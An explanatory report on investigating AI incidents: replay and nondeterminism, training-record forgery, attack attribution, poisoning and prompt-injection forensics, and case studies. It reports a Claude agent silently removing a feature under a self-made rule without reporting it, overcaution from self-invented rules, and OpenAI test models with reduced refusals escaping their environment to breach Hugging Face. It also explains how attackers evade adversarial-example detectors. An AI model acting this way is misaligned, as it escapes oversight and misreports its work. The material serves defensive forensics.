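In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that batching is the main reason a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which the parts of a GPU finish their work. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the program splits up its sums, so the rounding in one customer's answer depends on how many other people are using the service. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may change too.

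LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports how much outputs for the same prompt vary in SGLang, a program for serving language models. In 50 trials of one prompt with varying batch sizes, a model with eight billion weights gave three or four different outputs. A harder test mixed prompts of different lengths cut from one long text, and a single prompt length produced up to 18 different outputs. With software that always adds numbers in the same order, the output for each prompt did not vary in either test.

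Suppose, using invented figures, that replaying a long answer fails to reproduce the logged text 80% of the time when no one has tampered with the system and 95% of the time when someone has. A mismatch then multiplies the odds of tampering by only about 1.2.

Fixing the order of the sums makes the test much more informative but slows the service. When Thinking Machines tried this, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42, about 62% longer. LMSYS reduced the slowdown to an average of 34%, with results between 24% and 46%. At that point, its method didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging.

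Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* that such methods slow every request, even if only a few need to be repeatable. Their system generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in a fixed order and discards any that don't match. A bank could use this check for loan decisions and skip it for casual chat.

The operator has to turn on deterministic software before the incident. Turning it on afterwards makes new answers repeatable but doesn't recover the rounding that produced an old one. If a deterministic replay doesn't match the original answer, the cause could still be a hardware fault or an unrecorded setting rather than an attack. A match is easier to interpret because it shows that the recorded prompt, weights and software are enough to explain the answer, without supposing that a chip failed or that somebody tampered with the memory at that moment.

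### Repeating a training run

Training is harder to repeat because each step builds on the one before. LMSYS and the developers of slime, a training program, ran reinforcement learning twice on the same model with eight billion weights and got identical training curves. To do this, they had to fix settings in several software libraries and use an older version of one routine.

Repeating a training run in full also takes about as much computation as the original. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed that an outside auditor repeat the training and compare hashes of the checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, the auditor uses a binary search to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 checkpoints. In the paper's tests, runs matched exactly across three types of NVIDIA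 GPU, but the largest model had only 117 million weights.

Proof-of-learning schemes verify a training run by repeating only parts of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly so that a company could prove it had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own. The company saves checkpoints during training and records which examples it used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training steps and checks that the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint. An exact match isn't required, because rounding differs between honest runs. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

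Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that an attacker can forge a training record for a stolen model with far less computation than real training. The attacker invents the earlier checkpoints, then adjusts the training examples until a step on them appears to lead from one invented checkpoint to the next, much as an evasion attack adjusts an input.

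Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who included several of the original scheme's designers, found that a verifier could block the earlier attacks by changing some settings. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* presented attacks that took less computation and worked across settings. The verifier's tolerance is an obvious weakness, because if the invented checkpoints are close enough together, every gap falls within the range that the verifier has to accept as rounding.

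Even an unforgeable record would be of limited use to an investigator. Like a valid signature, it wouldn't rule out poisoned training data, and an investigator can already detect swapped weights with almost no effort by checking them against a safely stored hash. Making a record unforgeable is worth the extra work mainly when the investigator doesn't trust the company that trained the model.

### Anthropic's three bugs

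The bugs in Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem had separate causes and overlapped in time.

The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long prompts. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

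On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. An English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The error affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The last bug was in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. To choose the next token quickly, the chips used an approximate method of finding the most likely ones. The bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the best token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until late August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The company did not publish what share of traffic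 the wrong setting or the compiler bug affected.

A simple replay would not have reliably reproduced the compiler bug, because the bug's appearance depended on the batch size, which operations ran before or after it, and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never managed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects only a small share of requests is also hard to detect. Suppose a misrouted request gets a test question right 60% of the time instead of 80%. If the system misroutes 0.8% of requests, average accuracy falls by 0.16 points, and detecting that takes about a million test questions per window, by the sample-size formula from the drift example. If it misroutes 16%, accuracy falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 questions are enough. The test questions also have to pass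 through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Users noticed the problem before the evaluations detected it, but their reports conflicted. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to keep being sent there, while others had no trouble. The first complaints looked like the normal mix of feedback, and when they rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect the increase to the routine load change.

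Some people suspected that Anthropic was making its models worse on purpose. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company directly addressed such accusations in its notices that September. In the postmortem, Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The suspicion was understandable, since secretly saving computing power at busy times would also cause unannounced declines that varied by user and by hour.

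The details favour Anthropic's account. An attempt to save money would be unlikely to put Thai words into English answers, and the company gave the compiler's engineers a small program that triggers the bug. The explanation of the routing error depends more on Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't inspect.

### Later complaints, and one deliberate case

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes another wave of complaints to three changes:

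- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.
- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less made its programming worse. The first evaluations found no decline, but a broader set included one with a 3% drop.

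Staff had trouble reproducing the deletion bug because of two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment that ran only inside the company. A user's own records showed symptoms that largely matched Anthropic's later explanation. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, with less reasoning. Anthropic's postmortem didn't confirm everything in the audit.

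Anthropic chose the lower reasoning setting knowing that its tests showed slightly worse results, and told users about the change in the product. But the company says it never intentionally degrades its models. A record can therefore show that a change was deliberate without showing that anyone intended harm.

OpenAI's Codex investigation found several smaller causes rather than a single large one, including a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It may also have missed another problem, which *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the user johnzfitch, traces to a security-hardening change that OpenAI had released on 1 October 2025, four weeks before it published its findings. johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026, with a way to reproduce the problem, and a fix followed the next day.

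Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that in June 2026 Anthropic had the model give worse help with some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document published with the model, and critics found the paragraph within hours. The company apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

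An accuracy monitor would almost certainly have missed so rare a change, but the document settled the question of intent.

The episode also made later suspicions more plausible. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that in November 2026 users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when serving the model, but had limited some of its AI research skills during training. The spokesperson attributed some of the other reports to "overcaution", in which the model sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task.

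In one case, the head of a dating company posted timestamped records from a Claude agent. If the description is accurate, the agent agreed to add a racial filter, then later removed it under a rule of its own without reporting it. The records are better evidence of what happened than the finished software is, but they can't show whether Anthropic intended the behaviour.

### The ByteDance intern

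ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project's model training tasks. In the statement, which Futurism quotes, the company said the intern had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large models. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the company had dismissed the intern in August, and that it called online accounts of the damage exaggerated and inaccurate.

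Much of the rest of the story is alleged. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* repeats the claims that the intern exploited a flaw in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and disrupted training for nearly two months. The alleged motive was frustration over how the company distributed resources. TechNode (2024) reports that ByteDance rejected a claim that the incident affected more than 8,000 GPUs and caused millions of dollars in losses.

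| | Anthropic, 2025 | ByteDance, confirmed | ByteDance, alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Three infrastructure bugs | An intern's malicious interference | Malicious code, introduced through a Hugging Face flaw |
| Duration | About five weeks | Some time in summer 2024 | Nearly two months |
| Extent | Up to 16% of one model's requests | Training tasks in one research project | More than 8,000 GPUs |

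News reports sometimes confused the last two columns. Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* states that ByteDance confirmed the use of malicious code, but the statement it quotes mentions only malicious interference. Someone did post a recording about the intern uploading such code. it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* reports that a separate page appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub the same day, claiming the recording was fake.

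If the two-month figure is right, the team may have spent much of that time looking for an ordinary bug. The public evidence doesn't show whether it did, or what first made anyone suspect that a person was responsible. The case is good evidence that insiders do sabotage training, but other companies can learn little from it about which records would expose such insiders.

### What practitioners say they can investigate

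For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst said their main worries were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

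The Microsoft researchers concluded that security analysts had no useful view into machine-learning systems. They left open what evidence an investigator should collect after an attack, such as the model file, the queries, the training data or the hardware. They also couldn't say how the usual methods of identifying an attacker would apply to these systems.

The sample was small, left out startups and leaned towards security-conscious fields such as finance and health care. The interviews also covered only malicious failures, so they don't show how well these organisations could tell an attack from a fault.

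In a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced and attacks they feared. Organisations that had faced threats, or expected to become targets, had put more defences in place. Such surveys can count only the attacks that respondents recognised, so a company without the right logs may report no attacks even if it has been attacked.

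Kumar and colleagues suggested that a company look for gaps in its logs by carrying out the attacks it considers most harmful on its own system and checking whether someone could trace them from the logs. It could also simulate ordinary faults. For example, it could mislabel one batch of data to imitate an accident and another to imitate an attack, then give both sets of logs to an analyst who doesn't know which is which.

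## Can a defender tell which kind of attack occurred?

A defender who is sure that somebody attacked a system may still not know how. The bank's logs might show that an outsider had access for a week, but not whether that person changed the training data, the weights or the documents that an assistant consults. The symptoms are an obvious place to look for the answer, but each of them has many possible causes:

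| Symptom | Attacks that can cause it | Faults that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| General loss of accuracy | Poisoned training data, tampered weights, rowhammer | Drift, a software bug, a failing chip, the wrong model version |
| Errors on one class | Poisoning aimed at that class, evasion by people who want it missed | Too few examples of the class, a labelling mistake, concept drift |
| One strange output | Evasion, a backdoor's trigger, prompt injection, a poisoned document | An ordinary mistake, random choice of words, silent data corruption, an outdated document |
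| Leaked data | Prompt injection, queries designed to extract training data, a stolen password | A model that repeats text it memorised, wrong access settings, a bug that shows one customer another's answers |

Some form of poisoning can cause each of the first three symptoms, and prompt injection can cause either of the last two. A defender therefore can't identify the attack from a symptom or predict the symptom from the attack.

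An investigator can shorten the list by rerunning the same input with one part of the system replaced. Suppose the bank's filter approves an obviously fraudulent payment. If last month's copy of the model refuses it, the likely cause is something that has changed since, such as the weights or the latest training data. If the old copy approves it too, someone may have designed the payment to fool the model, both versions may have learned from the same bad data, or the model may simply be wrong about such payments.

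An outsider who sees only a system's answers can sometimes tell whether its operator has replaced part of it. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, reports identifying the model behind a chat agent with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. Recognising an agent's hidden standing instructions was harder. For instructions the method had never encountered, it ranked a true match above a false one about 77% of the time, or 94% with 50 conversations per agent. The method could help expose a swapped model or rewritten instructions, but probably not a prompt injection that affected a single conversation.

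### Was the input hostile, or was the model mistaken?

An attacker can make a model assign an image to a different class by changing it so slightly that people don't notice. An investigator who has the original can find the change by comparing the two versions. Usually only the altered version is available, so the investigator must try to detect the tampering from that image alone.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors that other researchers had proposed for this purpose, and defeated all of them. Their attack program starts with an image x and searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

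*(distance between x and x′)² + c × penalty*

The penalty falls as the model comes closer to giving the attacker's chosen label, and c sets the balance between the two aims. To also evade a detector, the attacker adds the detector's output to the penalty.

One of the ten detectors was a classifier for handwritten digits with an eleventh class for hostile images. It caught 98.5% of the hostile images that Carlini and Wagner made without accounting for the detector. When they ran the same program against the classifier with the extra class, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to an image grew by only about 10%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the detector had to flag 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of hostile ones, even when the attacker ignored it, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.75.

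The most resistant detector ran the model many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flagged images on which the answers varied. It caught 95% of hostile CIFAR-10 images when the attacker didn't know about it, and still caught 60% in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They then changed the penalty so that the attack had to work on many randomly reduced networks at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. Evading the detector required changes to the images about five times as large, but they were still too small to see.

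Researchers have concluded that no known intrinsic property separates hostile images from ordinary ones. A detector can still expose a careless attacker, so an alarm may be useful evidence if the detector's false-alarm rate is low. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because an attacker who knew about the detector could have avoided triggering it.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason to doubt such detectors. Tramèr proved that a detector that withstands changes up to some distance can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half as large, even though rejecting a hostile image sounds easier than classifying it correctly.

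Suppose a detector withstands changes of up to 10 units to a given image. This means that it accepts the original and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every version within 10 units. Now an attacker moves the image by 5 units and the detector rejects the result. The new classifier searches everything within 5 units of the altered image for an input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within that range. Any input the search finds is at most 5 + 5 = 10 units from the original, so the detector must label it correctly. The classifier outputs that label.

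Nobody knows an efficient way to do the search for a neural network, so it could take an impractical amount of computation. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that building a practical detector is as hard as building a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that it should still be taken seriously, because a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, and the construction needs no extra data.

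Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector was said to handle 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under changes of up to 2.9 units. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes of 1.45 units, but the best known one reached only 30%. More likely, the detector's designers hadn't tried a strong enough attack. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks not designed to evade them.

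The proof needs a consistent measure of distance between inputs. It doesn't cover an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, because the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't behave like a distance. It also has little bearing on prompt injection, where the hostile text can be as long as the attacker likes.

### Putting a name to the attack

If an investigator already knows that an image is hostile, traces in the image may reveal which program made it. In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to identify which of three well-known attack programs had made an image. On CIFAR-10 it was right 50% to 78% of the time, depending on the model under attack and the version of the programs, compared with 33% for guessing. On handwritten digits it was right 66% to 100% of the time. In the worst case, it correctly identified only 10% of the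 images made by one of the programs.

The network also often identified the type of model the attacker had used to prepare the image, but in several tests it did no better than chance at identifying the program's settings. Dotter and colleagues tested whether the network was merely measuring the size of the alteration, but couldn't draw a conclusion.

A company that kept the model's answers but not the images could train a classifier on those answers alone, as Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2021) did in *Fortify Machine Learning Production Systems*. They altered 250 photographs from the ImageNetV2 collection with six attacks on each of five models. They dropped one model because of a software error. The classifier named the type of attack with an average precision of 37%, against 20% for guessing among the five attacks in the results. When it named one common attack, FGM, it was right only 18%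 of the time. It separated hostile from clean images with an average precision of about 66%. An investigation could not rely much on results this weak.

Neither classifier had an "unknown" option, so each would have to label a new attack as a known one. Suppose attack A would produce the evidence one time in a million, and attacks B and C one time in ten million each. A classifier that considers only these three, and treats them as equally common, gives A a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 83%. The probability is high even though the evidence fits none of the attacks well, because the three probabilities have to add up to 100%. Both classifiers would also have to label an innocent mistake as an attack.

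Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2023), in *SEA*, had better results by studying how the attacker built the hostile input. An attacker without access to the model's weights often sends a long series of slightly different images and watches how the answers change. SEA, their forensic program, measures the difference between consecutive queries, which can reveal steps such as adding random noise or searching along a line between two images. It then uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for inferring unseen steps from their effects, to estimate how often each step follows another, and the resulting small table serves as the attack's fingerprint.

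The researchers gave SEA one recorded example of each of 11 attack variants and asked it to name later attacks. It was right more than 90% of the time on ImageNet photographs and pictures of faces, and 80% to 83% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 9% for guessing. The fingerprints were detailed enough to expose programming errors. In one widely used library, more than half the queries from two attacks were duplicates, which distinguished them from the same attacks in another library.

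SEA can also label an attack as unknown if its fingerprint isn't similar enough to any in the database. When the researchers removed each attack from the database in turn, "unknown" was SEA's first choice only 46% of the time. Most of the confusion was between close variants of the same attack, where a wrong name may still be a useful lead. Gao and colleagues don't aim to identify the attacker. They stress that infinitely many programs could produce the same series of queries, so the result is only the most likely source among known attacks.

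This method needs the full series of queries. If the bank keeps a random 1%, an attack with 1,000 queries leaves about ten in the log, and the chance that any two of them were consecutive is only about 10%. The method also fails if the attacker prepares the hostile input on a different model and sends it once. Live monitors of query history miss this kind of attack too. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, note that the designers of several monitors have claimed 100% robustness against attacks that use trial queries, but didn't build them to stop attacks that need none.

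### Tracing a bad output to the training data

An investigator who suspects poisoning tries to find the training examples responsible for a known bad output. The most direct method is to remove some examples, retrain the model and see whether the output changes, but doing this for every possible group of examples would take far too much computation.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that takes less computation. A program groups training examples by their effect on the model's weights. It then "unlearns" a group by adjusting the weights to approximate those of a model trained without it. If the bad output doesn't depend on that group, the program rules the group out. It repeats this with the remaining examples until only the suspected poison is left.

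Shan and colleagues tested this on six poisoning attacks against image and malware classifiers. The poisoned examples were mislabeled in three of the attacks and correctly labeled in the rest. In every attack, more than 98.4% of the examples that the program flagged as the cause were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

An investigator needs the training data and a record of how the model was trained because, according to the notes published with the code, unlearning must use the same settings as the original training. The two percentages measure how well the program sorts examples after a poisoning attack, so before relying on it to explain an error, the bank would also want to know how often it identifies a group of examples as the cause when nobody poisoned anything. Correctly identifying the examples that caused an error doesn't establish that someone planted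 them deliberately.

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates, so nobody has a central dataset to search. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) therefore trace a bad output to the devices whose updates caused it. They prove that their method separates malicious from honest devices under a formal definition of poisoning, and they tested it on five datasets. The method works only after somebody has found an input that the poisoned model gets wrong.

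For larger models, investigators may have to settle for an estimate of each example's influence. Let the loss measure how unlikely the model considers the bad output, and let n be the number of training examples. Removing an example z then raises that loss by roughly

*g_bad · H⁻¹ g_z ÷ n*

Here g_bad lists how the loss on the bad output responds to a small change in each weight, and g_z does the same for the loss on example z. H describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the weights change. A large positive result means removing z would make the bad output less likely, so z is suspect.

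The formula assumes that training settled at a minimum of the loss and that removing one example changes the weights only slightly. For a model with a billion weights, H would also have 10^18 entries, so programs have to approximate it. If an attacker plants 250 nearly identical documents, each could get a low score even though together they caused the behaviour, because removing any one may change almost nothing when the other 249 have the same effect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating influence estimates as indicators rather than proof, since the estimates are sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce.

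An attacker can also manipulate the scores. In one test from *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), an adversary with full knowledge of the model raised its share of the credit for the model's results from 0.98% to 6.49%. Attacks without that knowledge were only slightly less effective. These adversaries wanted more credit, as a data seller might if paid according to the data's influence. A poisoner would instead want to avoid blame, and might try to make somebody else's data look influential.

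### Tracing a bad output to a document

A language model's bad answer may come from text in its input, such as an email, a web page or a document from a retrieval store. Such text can be easier to investigate than poisoned training data, because the investigator can remove a passage and run the model again without retraining it.

If the model received 20 passages, testing it with one passage removed at a time takes 20 runs, or several times as many if the answers vary at random. If the bad output disappears only when a certain passage is missing, that passage probably contributed to it. The test fails when two passages contain the same hostile instruction, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Testing every pair takes another 190 runs, and testing every combination takes about a million.

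The opposite test is to give the model only the suspect passage. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the financial assistant that promoted a fraudulent product, the firm shows that the suspicious entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. That makes the entry a less likely explanation, but it could still have worked in combination with something else, such as a poisoned model.

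Both tests need the complete text that the model received. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank this text among the shortest-lived evidence, because it usually disappears with the request unless somebody logged it. The document store lasts longer but keeps changing, so a copy made a week later may no longer contain the hostile document. Training data lasts longest and is often the best evidence of poisoning, but the company that built the model usually holds it. So the party that first notices the harm may no longer have the text or the hostile document, and may not have access to the training data.

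A defender who finds the passage may still not know what kind of incident occurred. A hidden instruction to send customer records to a stranger is strong evidence of prompt injection, since an honest author would have no reason to write one. But a wrong interest rate in a document could be the result of either poisoning or a typing error.

### AI forensics

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) proposed a discipline for such investigations. They defined it as the scientific and legal methods for collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. Its questions include what led to the failure, whether somebody caused it maliciously, who was responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it.

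Baggili and Behzadan based their proposal partly on the test that US federal courts apply to expert evidence. A court considers whether a method has been tested, has a known error rate, has been published and peer-reviewed, and is generally accepted by experts. Methods that name or trace attacks on AI systems are weakest on error rates. Researchers have measured these rates on their own attacks, and the rates could be quite different in real incidents, where the attack may be new or may not have happened at all. Seven years later, Dehghantanha and Homayoun still describe the field as fragmented, and say that their own procedure has not been evaluated on a collection of real investigations.

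In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) start from a confirmed incident and ask whether a particular AI system caused it, and why. In their fictional example, a delivery drone drops a parcel on someone because an attacker added pictures of that person to the training images labelled as landing zones. Finding those pictures would give an investigator good evidence of deliberate poisoning, since a careless engineer would be unlikely to label one particular person as a landing zone. But the attacker could restore the original model after the attack, leaving nothing unusual on the drone. Retraining an identical copy for tests is also difficult.

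### Attackers who know the method

All of these methods depend on somebody having kept the right records, and most also need a hostile input or a bad output to start from. They differ more in whether their designers tested them against an adaptive attacker:

| Method | Records needed | What the investigator must already know | Tested against adaptive attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotter and colleagues | The altered image | That the image is hostile | No |
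| Ciolino and colleagues | The model's output | That an attack occurred | No |
| Gao and colleagues | The series of queries | The final hostile input | Yes |
| Shan and colleagues | Training data and settings | A bad output | Yes, with four countermeasures |
| Jia and colleagues | Each device's updates | A misclassified input | Yes |

Dotter and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to their attribution model could train hostile images to mislead it. They also expect that combining several models when preparing an image would confuse the traces.

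Gao and colleagues argue that an investigator has an advantage over a live detector, which has to work during the attack. An investigator can keep improving the analysis of a recorded attack, which the attacker can no longer change. Their tests partly support this. When an attacker mixed noisy dummy queries into one type of attack, SEA's accuracy on the first such incident fell from 93% to below 60%. After the researchers added the altered attack's fingerprint to the database, SEA recognised the next such incident every time.

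However, the next attack used the same method. If an attacker changed methods each time, SEA's accuracy would stay at its first-incident level. Changing methods takes effort, though, and the correct attack was still among SEA's top three choices about 95% of the time, so the evidence would have some value.

The designers of the three methods tested against adaptive attackers also chose the attacks, so their results are weaker evidence than a failed attack by a determined outsider would be. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the randomised detector also failed, and the detector would have seemed fairly robust if they had stopped there.

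## Can a defender tell who did it?

A defender can seldom tell who was behind an attack from how it worked. Suppose the bank finds that someone used a stolen password to change its training data. The connection came from a rented server, but the server's owner may be another victim. The commands came from a hacking program or an AI agent, which many people can download or rent. Whoever ran the tool may have been working for a client or a government, and the purpose may have been fraud, spying or an experiment that went wrong.

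The investigator therefore has to identify the machine, the tool or model, the operator, whoever the operator was acting for, and the intent. An investigator who is 90% sure of each answer, assuming the previous ones are right, can be only 59% sure that all five are right (0.9⁵).

### Attribution by degrees

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a matter of degree, though many people treat it as a problem that an investigator either solves or doesn't. They separate three levels of analysis: tactical (how the attack worked), operational (its overall design and the attacker's profile), and strategic (who was responsible and why).

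Uncertainty usually grows from the first level of attribution to the last. Traces on a server can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to form and test hypotheses to explain the motive. Ordinary crime may be an exception, because a wish for money is easier to recognise than a political aim. More technical detail doesn't necessarily help at the later levels. For example, a bank could record every command an intruder typed and still not know who the intruder was.

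Attribution also depends on what sources the investigator has. A company may have only its own server logs, while a government may also have informants and intercepted messages. Governments often can't publish such evidence without exposing how they got it, so the public may hear a confident conclusion but see little of what supports it.

Rid and Buchanan also point out that the damage largely determines how much effort goes into an investigation. If an intrusion causes no obvious harm, the victim may just improve its defences rather than investigate further. Many model thefts probably cause no obvious harm.

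They distrust attempts to express attribution as a formula, which can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. That is a fair criticism of any calculation with invented probabilities, including the 59% above. Such figures help show which assumptions matter, but an investigator shouldn't put them in an accusation.

### Planted clues

Attackers can also leave evidence that points to somebody else. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went offline, so people couldn't print their tickets, and reporters lost Wi-Fi at the opening ceremony. Security researchers soon noticed that the malware resembled the tools of several known groups.

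Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, reviewed these clues later that month:

| Clue in the malware | Suspect | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It looked for a file with a name like one used in an earlier bank attack | Lazarus | Researchers had published the name |
| It erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus | Researchers had published the method |
| It shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool | APT3 | The tool came from Mimikatz, a program anyone can download |
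| It generated encryption keys with a function seen only in one group's malware | APT10 | Someone may have copied the function |
| It spread through networks in a similar way to NotPetya, malware from 2017 | NotPetya's makers | Other attackers can use the same methods |

Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and that the malware alone could not identify the attacker.

The most persuasive clue was the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools write into most programs. It lists the tools that produced each part of the program. The component that erased files had exactly the same header as an earlier Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both.

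*The devil's in the Rich header*, a Securelist article from the Russian security company Kaspersky, explains how researchers could tell that the header was forged. The header described a program made with Visual Studio 6, an old set of Microsoft tools. But the program referred to a file that didn't exist when those tools came out, and it had startup code that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky's researchers also found a version of the program whose header looked genuine, apparently built about 100 minutes after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. They suspect that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

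Suppose Lazarus leaves this header in half of its attacks. If another group would produce it by chance one time in 100,000, a match multiplies the odds that Lazarus was responsible by 50,000. If the other group would forge it one time in 20, the match multiplies those odds by only ten. Attackers have more reason to fake a clue as more investigators rely on it.

Anyone with a copy of the malware could repeat Kaspersky's check rather than trust the company. The check greatly weakened the case against Lazarus but did not identify the real attacker. The UK government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, in a statement cited in *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case study from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre.

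### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which the company's data-processing system ran as code. The intruder then took credentials and reached several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

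Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events and used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence in hours rather than days. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The company could give the public and the police a useful report without naming a suspect, whether or not the law required one.

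It could also tell that an AI agent was behind the intrusion, probably one built on a framework for security research. It didn't know which model the agent used, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The company had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse for the test, and they had left their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's guess about the security-research framework had been close, but neither of its two guesses involved a company testing its own model.

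### How the two investigations met

OpenAI didn't know at first that it was responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. According to its technical report, published in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, but nobody yet connected it to the breach.

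On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files in an account on an outside storage service. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face said that it had also found the same storage account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

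OpenAI's report says the matching credentials made a connection "possible" and treats the other two matches as further support. This caution was sensible because the agents had used credentials that people had accidentally left public, and a second intruder could have found the same ones. The server's name was not conclusive either, because an intruder could have broken into OpenAI and used its server to attack others. All three matching by coincidence would have been much less likely.

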